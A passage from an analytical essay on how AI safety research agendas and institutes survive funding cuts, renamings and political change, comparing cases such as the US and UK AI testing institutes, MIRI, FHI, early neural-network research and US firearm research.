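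They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few people and would collapse without them. This is less striking because a similar pattern appeared when they randomly shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the same authors. The top 1% still appeared on 53% of the chains, and the top 5% on 86%. Most research networks depend on a few prolific authors, whether or not they contain two camps. The evidence for a divide between the fields is stronger. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of the pairs of safety and ethics authors, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

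Roytburg and Miller also classified 51% of the authors in the network as mixed, so many people have done at least some work that touches both subjects. The data come from conferences, so they probably include many safety researchers who have never applied for a fellowship or posted on LessWrong.

A more recent survey suggests that training partly explains the divide. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17. Technical researchers collaborated less across disciplines than the others and tended to see less value in research with human subjects. The survey found most of its respondents through a conference for both fields, so it probably underrepresents people who avoid the other field. Bo and colleagues also note that AI safety has responded to its critics by expanding into subjects such as technical governance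 and the safety of whole systems.

### Reputation in place of proof

Much AI safety research concerns dangers that have not yet occurred. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly chapter on the field's donors, points out that this limits useful feedback on which efforts work. When results are hard to check, people rely more on the opinions of those they trust.

MATS (2026) found that, in its own admissions, references from people at AI safety organizations were more strongly associated with success than other references, but added little to predictions of how mentors would later rate a fellow. The full application explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in those ratings, depending on the cohort. The ratings are also imperfect. Mentors scored several qualities separately, but the scores mostly rose and fell together, which suggests mentors were recording a general impression.

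This could make criticism risky. A newcomer who thinks that a famous researcher is wrong may need a reference from that researcher's friends. Nobody can count the people who keep quiet for this reason, and sharp disagreements do appear on the forums, including some of the criticism described here. The Survival and Flourishing Fund withdrew a grant over a researcher's public statements, which shows that researchers can lose funding for speaking out, though the fund did not present its decision as a judgment of the research.

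MATS has tried to make fellows less dependent on their mentors. In a 2023 reply to concerns about rapid growth, it said that separate staff helped fellows with problems they would not want to raise with the person evaluating them. MATS has also published unflattering findings about its selection process. One finding was that, in three cohorts, a coding test helped predict whom it admitted but not how well mentors later thought the fellows did.

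Another reply is that established academic standards might have prevented the field from starting. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers who built their own institutions left behind academia's drawbacks, and perhaps some of its strengths. They could work on unfashionable questions and publish quickly, but had less contact with independent critics.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes firmer rules for safety research. Other AI researchers usually try to show that a system can do something, but safety researchers often need to show that it will not do something, even when an adversary tries to provoke it. Navaie argues that such claims need stronger evidence. In a trial check of ten alignment papers, Navaie found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its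 central claim, though nine discussed their limitations.

The sample was only ten papers, coded by one person, so the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28%. Navaie did not test ordinary machine learning papers in the same way, so alignment research may be no worse. The shortage of independent checks is still serious, because wrongly concluding that a system is safe could do great harm.

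Navaie's proposed code has eight principles, one of which is independent verification. It also includes a scoring scheme that conferences, funders and laboratories could use, and four levels of disclosure that would let researchers have dangerous or commercially sensitive work checked without releasing all of it. A researcher who followed the code when competitors did not would spend more time on each paper than they do. Funders could remove this disadvantage by requiring the same checks from everyone and paying for them, which would also let newcomers earn a reputation by testing other people's claims.

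Roytburg and Miller would rather bring in different people. They want conferences to create joint sessions that require technical researchers and social scientists to write papers together, with mixed panels reviewing the work. They also suggest shared tests that require a model both to resist attempts to get around its safeguards and to treat different groups fairly.

### When researchers join AI companies

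Many people who successfully enter the field take jobs at the companies whose products they worry about. Granted AI's *The AI Alignment Funding Boom* reports that more than 40% of the first group in Anthropic's safety fellowship joined Anthropic full-time. The company paid fellows $3,850 a week, about three times what MATS paid in summer 2026. The four-month fellowship trains researchers and lets Anthropic try out potential employees.

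Retention figures can hide what people go on to do. Clay estimated that 4.5% of the fellows in the sample, about 30 people, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. An earlier alumni report by MATS mentioned two people at Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. One described the job as "alignment and pretraining", which shows how hard it can be to decide whether someone has left the field.

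Some researchers hired by companies count as retained and others as lost, depending on whether they continue to work on safety and can publish the results. The same applies to researchers who leave university projects.

One reader of Clay's analysis pointed out that fellowships could also draw people away from work on making AI more capable. A fellow who takes a job in pretraining might have done so anyway, while one who joins a safety team might have gone into pretraining without the fellowship. To estimate the net effect, programs would need to record applicants' plans before admission, then ask both accepted and rejected applicants every few years which team they work on and whether they can publish.

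## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Training programs can replace researchers who leave, but they cannot keep an institute open or stop a government from dropping a question. The seven cases differ in whether the supply of researchers, the institute, or the government's interest in the question survived.

| Case | What changed | Questions | Methods | People | Organizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
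| US center | Two new names, several directors, a halt to publication | Mostly kept; fairness dropped | Kept, but results withheld | Some stayed | Survived with less independence |
| UK AISI | New name, new department, more money | Mostly kept; bias dropped | Kept | Staff grew | Survived |
| NSF safety program | No third round of awards | Partly continued in AI Forge | Too early to tell | Too early to tell | Program ended |
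| FTX grantees | Their donor went bankrupt | Mostly kept | Mostly kept | Some left; nobody counted them | Groups with several donors survived |
| MIRI and FHI | MIRI dropped its theorists; Oxford closed FHI | Kept elsewhere | Partly kept | Many joined other groups | MIRI turned to campaigning; FHI closed |
| Neural networks | Funders preferred symbolic AI | Partly kept, in other disciplines | Kept | A few persisted | The three main US groups stopped |
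| Firearm research | Congress redirected the CDC's money | Kept on a small scale | Kept, but some surveys lapsed | A small core stayed | The CDC survived but avoided the subject |

In every case, someone kept working on the research questions or closely related ones. Whether an organization survived is a poor guide to whether its research did. The CDC's injury center stayed open for more than 20 years while largely avoiding gun research, and FHI closed after its best-known subjects had already spread elsewhere. The entries about people are the least certain because funders rarely record where their former grantees go.

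### Laws and funders

Whether an institution has a founding statute explains little of this pattern. UK AISI and the US center both lack one, yet UK AISI has grown and the US center still exists. The CDC had a firmer legal basis in 1996 but still gave up most of its firearm research.

Dedicated funding in the annual budget mattered more. The CDC returned to firearm research on a larger scale when Congress funded it, and Congress has kept funding it since, against the president's wishes. The US center's $10 million also outlasted a change of president. But the CDC's appropriation did not protect CDC staff from the 2025 layoffs.

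Having several funders helped the Alignment Research Center survive the collapse of FTX, while a doctoral student with one promised grant had to suspend his studies. Neural network research in the 1970s also had more than one source of support, because its researchers worked for employers in several countries. Firearm researchers combined money from foundations, states and their own universities. UK AISI, however, has prospered while depending mainly on one government.

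The independence of funders matters as much as their number. Suppose that each funder has a 20% chance of withdrawing over five years for its own reasons, and that there is also a 10% chance of a shock that makes all of them withdraw together. With *n* funders, the chance of losing every one is:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2^*n*

The risk is 28% with one funder, 11% with three and 10% with ten. These percentages are invented, but under any such assumptions, as funders are added, most of the remaining risk soon comes from what they have in common. For several of AI safety's largest donors, that common factor is the value of shares in AI companies.

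FHI closed because Oxford would not let it hire, even though it had willing donors. Researchers should therefore consider who can block their work as well as who might fund it.

### Users, skills and trainees

People who need research results have a reason to defend the researchers. By May 2026 the US center had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often gave it models with reduced or removed safeguards so its staff could measure the models' capabilities, and experts from other agencies took part. When the center came under pressure that June, OpenAI talked to officials about preserving the center's power, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

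Despite this support, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the center to stop publishing its reports. Some of their colleagues complained that Trump's June order had given a new group work that the center was already doing. As demand for AI testing grew, more agencies wanted to control it. A user of the tests can therefore keep the testing going without protecting the organization that does it or outsiders' access to the results.

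This explanation also doesn't fully fit the older cases. Doctors and police forces could have used research on gun injuries, but the NRA had more influence in Congress. Some of MIRI's former theorists had no customer and kept working without a salary.

Having skills that other employers will pay for helps researchers stay employed more than it helps them continue the same research. The neural network group at SRI moved into robotics and kept its jobs, and Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford applied its learning method to antennas, but both gave up their original research topics. Abram Demski, whose work on agent foundations few people would pay for, lost his income but continued the same research. The UK AISI researchers who helped found Resolution could keep both their income and their research topic because a donor was willing to pay for similar work. A large job market therefore helps an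 agenda only if some employers in it want the same research.

The supply of trainees seems to affect how fast a field recovers more than whether its questions survive. Firearm researchers recruited slowly and often failed to pass on their expertise. Few students studied neural networks in the 1970s, but the field still grew quickly in the late 1980s, mostly with people who had already trained as engineers, physicists or psychologists. A field can recruit from neighboring fields if it has a method newcomers can learn quickly, but they cannot supply data that nobody collected when funding was scarce.

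### How to tell a new name from new research

A new name may or may not come with a real change in the research, and officials' statements are a poor way to tell. Peter Kyle insisted that UK AISI's work "won't change", but his department announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Comparing what researchers did before and after the name change is more reliable.

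| What to compare | If only the name changed | If the research changed |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Nearly all the old ones remain | Some are missing or off limits |
| Methods | Staff run the same tests | Staff need different techniques or data |
| People and money | Each subject keeps a similar share | A subject loses its team or budget |
| Results | The same readers can see them | Fewer people can see them |

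If the research changed months before the name did, the new name cannot have caused the change, though it may make the change harder to reverse.

By this test, UK AISI mostly just changed its name, since it kept most of its questions and methods. The main exception is bias, which may have stopped being a priority before the renaming. In October 2024, UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* listed the institute's testing priorities, and its examples of harm to society were manipulation and unsafe advice, not bias. The minister's announcement still mattered, because staff can return to a neglected subject more easily than to one their minister has ruled out. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that the government had "explicitly cut out" attention to bias.

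The US center also kept its main tests. In May 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described its core function as largely unchanged. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements with the center to fit the new administration's priorities. The largest change was the halt to publication in June 2026, which someone following only the center's name changes would have missed because it came a year after the first renaming and more than three months before the second.

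Even fairness, which the Trump administration had removed from the skills it wanted, may have kept a small place at NIST. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the center's partner consortium dropped "safety" from its name in 2026. One of its six new task groups will deal with the "bias and limitations of generative tools". NIST has published little about the consortium's work, so the task group's title is weak evidence of research.

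Research can also change while its name stays the same. Seth and Sankarapu describe how interpretability research at Google DeepMind shifted from trying to reverse-engineer models in detail toward simpler, more practical methods. This was partly because a leading technique for separating a model's internal activity into meaningful parts did worse than simple classifiers on practical tasks. A funder who supported "interpretability" before and after the shift would have paid for rather different research. The researchers had a scientific reason to change, which comparing their work before and after would not reveal on its own.

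Relabeling works best when a funder objects to a word. A climate researcher at the University of Illinois told Grist that proposals "that say everything but 'climate change'" were getting through with no problem, even when the subject was obvious. Under Biden, an application for research on midwestern farming included a line about talking to a diverse group of farmers. CIFAR's program on neural networks did not use the words "neural networks", and Daniel Webster's proposals to study violence won CDC grants while avoiding the word "guns".

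Relabeling is much less useful when a funder dislikes what the research may find. A new title could not have hidden that Arthur Kellermann was studying whether a gun at home raises the risk of homicide. Relabeling also would not have helped FTX's grantees, whose donor had run out of money, or MIRI's theorists, whose employers understood their work well and had lost hope in it.

A new label can also have unintended consequences. The Commerce Department preserved the US center's testing by presenting it as a matter of national security and competition. Once officials saw AI testing as a security problem, the security agencies had a strong claim to run it. According to the Hindustan Times article, a June 2026 national security memo mentioned security officials in its section on AI threats but not the center. Models capable of serious cyberattacks would probably have drawn in these agencies whatever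 the testing was called, but the label gave the center little ground to object.

### A theory of intellectual movements

Sociologists have tried to explain more generally why some research programs succeed against opposition. In *A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements*, Frickel and Gross (2005) set out the conditions under which these movements emerge, gain prestige and become reasonably stable. They define a movement as an organized, collective effort to change the ideas or practices of a field against its existing norms. Such an effort is political because its success would redistribute attention, posts and money. Muehlhauser, who was then running MIRI, interviewed Frickel about the theory in *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements* (2014), so at least one early AI safety institute took an interest in how movements like its own succeed.

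Frickel and Gross offer four propositions:

- **Grievance:** a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status thinkers are unhappy with the main ideas of the day.
- **Resources:** it is more likely to succeed when it has access to money, jobs, equipment and prestige.
- **Recruitment:** it is more likely to succeed when its members have places where they can meet potential recruits repeatedly.
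- **Framing:** its success depends on presenting its ideas in terms that matter to people already in the field.

The proposition about grievance fits the revival of neural networks, when established psychologists and physicists had become dissatisfied with older approaches. It fits the start of AI safety less well, because Eliezer Yudkowsky had no academic post, and Yoshua Bengio and other famous computer scientists joined the public warnings only after the field had institutes and donors. High-status supporters may have mattered more for the field's access to governments than for its start.

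Money and posts helped in most of the cases, but the proposition about resources is partly circular, because winning resources is also much of what "success" means. MIRI, however, gave up its research even though it had enough money for two years, so resources cannot make up for a loss of belief among the people in charge.

Of the possible explanations for why a research agenda survives, recruitment fits these cases best. Neural network researchers made little use of one another's work until they began meeting in La Jolla, and CIFAR's summer schools later brought in students when the subject was unfashionable. Firearm research went 20 years without a national conference, and mentors warned students away from the field. AI safety has forums, shared offices and fellowships, and it has recruited quickly.

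Framing also matters in the government cases, but often for an audience that Frickel and Gross's theory doesn't cover. Their theory is about persuading colleagues in an intellectual field, while UK AISI also has to persuade ministers. Its alignment team turns problems about dangerous AI into problems that theoretical computer scientists recognize, and presents the same work to the government as a way to increase trust and growth. FHI did well with donors but badly with the philosophers who employed it. A description that suits one audience can fail with another, and researchers may need the support of both.

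Frickel told Muehlhauser that ideas win when their champions "strategically organize support for their projects", although he accepted that new ideas are also necessary. Memory transfer had supporters in several disciplines and still failed, which suggests that support alone is not enough.

### Why seven cases cannot settle the matter

Six factors that can each be present or absent give 64 possible combinations, and seven cases can cover at most seven of them. The factors also tend to occur together. AI safety has many trainees, skills in demand and rich donors, so these cases cannot separate the effect of the training from that of the money. Rost similarly warns that a comparison of six AI governance systems has too few cases to establish causes, though it can reveal patterns. Frickel considers single case studies a weak guide to broader conditions and wants more research that compares movements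 directly.

Survivorship bias is a worse problem. It arises when people study only the things that lasted and mistake their common features for the reasons they lasted. Suppose 100 fields lose their funding and 20 recover. If 15 of those 20 had relabeled their work, a historian of the survivors would find that 75% had done so and might recommend it to everyone. But if 60 of the 80 that disappeared had also relabeled, the rate among the failures would be 75% too, and relabeling would have made no difference. All seven cases here left researchers or former staff who could describe what happened, while a field that vanished in 1975 may have left only a few unread papers.

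Frickel and Gross tried to limit this bias by including failed movements among their examples. Babina and colleagues avoided it more thoroughly by selecting fields whose federal funding had suddenly fallen, regardless of what happened afterwards. Researchers could do the same for AI by listing every grant and team that lost its main funder in 2025 and tracing all of them five years later, including the obscure ones.

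Funding for AI safety has also grown unusually fast. The private funders on Manifund's list expected to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, so a researcher who lost one grant had an unusually good chance of finding another. Firearm researchers after 1996 had nothing comparable. The field's survival so far is therefore weak evidence about how it would cope with a fall in AI share prices that hurt donors, companies and tax revenues together. Several cases are also very recent. Less than two years have passed since the US center and UK AISI dropped "safety" from their names. In 1972, three years after *Perceptrons* appeared, an observer could not have known whether neural network research would recover.

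### When an agenda should end

Survival is not always a good result, because some research stops producing anything useful while holding people and money that could do more elsewhere. The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a way to recognize this in *Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1970). In his account, scientists in a research program share a core of ideas, and when a prediction fails, they change a surrounding assumption rather than the core. He calls the program "progressive" if these changes lead to new predictions and some of them come true, and "degenerating" if the changes only explain away failures.

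Astronomy has a clear example of each. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Urbain Le Verrier calculated the planet's position, and in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that spot. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from predictions, and Le Verrier proposed another hidden planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever confirmed a sighting. In 1915 Einstein explained Mercury's orbit with a new theory of gravity.

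By this standard, a funder in the late 1960s had good reason to call neural networks degenerating. Researchers kept promising results from larger machines that they could not train. After 1986 the program became progressive again, with a training method that solved problems the older machines could not. Lakatos accepted that programs can recover and thought it could be rational to stay with one in decline, as long as its supporters were honest about its record. But he thought research foundations should refuse to fund a declining program.

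Paul Feyerabend objected that his friend Imre Lakatos had left no practical rule for when to abandon a declining research program, because if a scientist may wait for a recovery, waiting never becomes unreasonable. This is a strong objection to any fixed deadline for scientists, but funders can respond by adjusting how much they spend. A small program like CIFAR's can help researchers who already have posts continue work on a declining idea, while large budgets go to work that is producing new results. This approach would have preserved the core of neural network research at little cost and limited the money lost on memory transfer.

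Lakatos's test works better for AI safety research that makes predictions researchers can soon check. Researchers who develop a way to detect deception in today's models can predict how well it will work on the next generation and then check. If they have to explain away a failed prediction after every release, the agenda is degenerating. A mathematical theory of agents far more capable than any existing system makes few such predictions. Its supporters would have to show progress in other ways, such as proofs that solve an old problem without creating an equally serious new one.

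MIRI's decisions also involved how much time remains, which Lakatos did not consider. Nate Soares was judging progress when he concluded that MIRI's 2017 research program had largely failed. In 2024, MIRI's leaders stopped supporting agent foundations mainly because they did not expect any alignment research to succeed soon enough. A program can be making discoveries and still be too slow, but that judgment depends on a forecast of when dangerous AI will arrive. It weakens if the forecast changes or governments delay the technology. Institutes that close a program should therefore record whether the reason was lack of progress or lack of time, so that others know when reopening it would make sense.

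When Congress cut funding for firearm research in 1996, many of its members objected to how people might use the results. Congress did not find that the researchers had run out of discoveries or time, so a cut of this kind is not evidence about the quality of a research agenda.

### The case for letting funders choose the direction

Researchers are not neutral judges of when to change subject, because they have spent years on their methods and may sincerely overrate the questions those methods can answer. *The Elasticity of Science* showed that moving them is expensive, but it also found that the extra cost may be more than repaid because the targeted grants attracted more productive scientists. A funder who wants research on a new danger may therefore do well to ask for it explicitly and pay a premium.

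The effect of directed funding also seems to be temporary. LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), an article on the same research, reports that the changes in scientists' direction fade after four to five years. Funders therefore have less reason to fear a mistake, since scientists can drift back, but one round of grants is unlikely to build a lasting field. *Government Funding and the Direction of Academic Energy Research* notes that most of this evidence comes from medicine. AI researchers may change subjects more easily because many need only a computer.

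Public funders also have a democratic argument for setting research priorities. Taxpayers pay for UK AISI, and British ministers answer to voters for what it does. If ministers want more research on fraud and child abuse and less on biased outputs, they are making the sort of choice that elected governments exist to make. Scientists can advise against that choice, but their expertise in AI does not entitle them to public money for a particular question.

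This argument supports choosing which questions to study, but not hiding the answers. Voters can object when ministers publicly move money from one subject to another, and a later government can reverse the decision. But if officials stop a testing center from publishing, voters cannot tell whether the work was good or whether the government acted on it. The argument is also weaker for private donors, who are not accountable to voters and whose grantees have little recourse if a donor's priorities change.

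Funders can reduce the harm of changing direction by applying the change to new awards and letting existing ones run to their end. NSF's safety awards from 2023 kept their holders paid through the change of government. The researchers whose grants NSF canceled in April 2025 had no such time to finish their experiments, find other money or help their students move. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* suggests another approach, making grants flexible enough that researchers can follow a promising new direction themselves.
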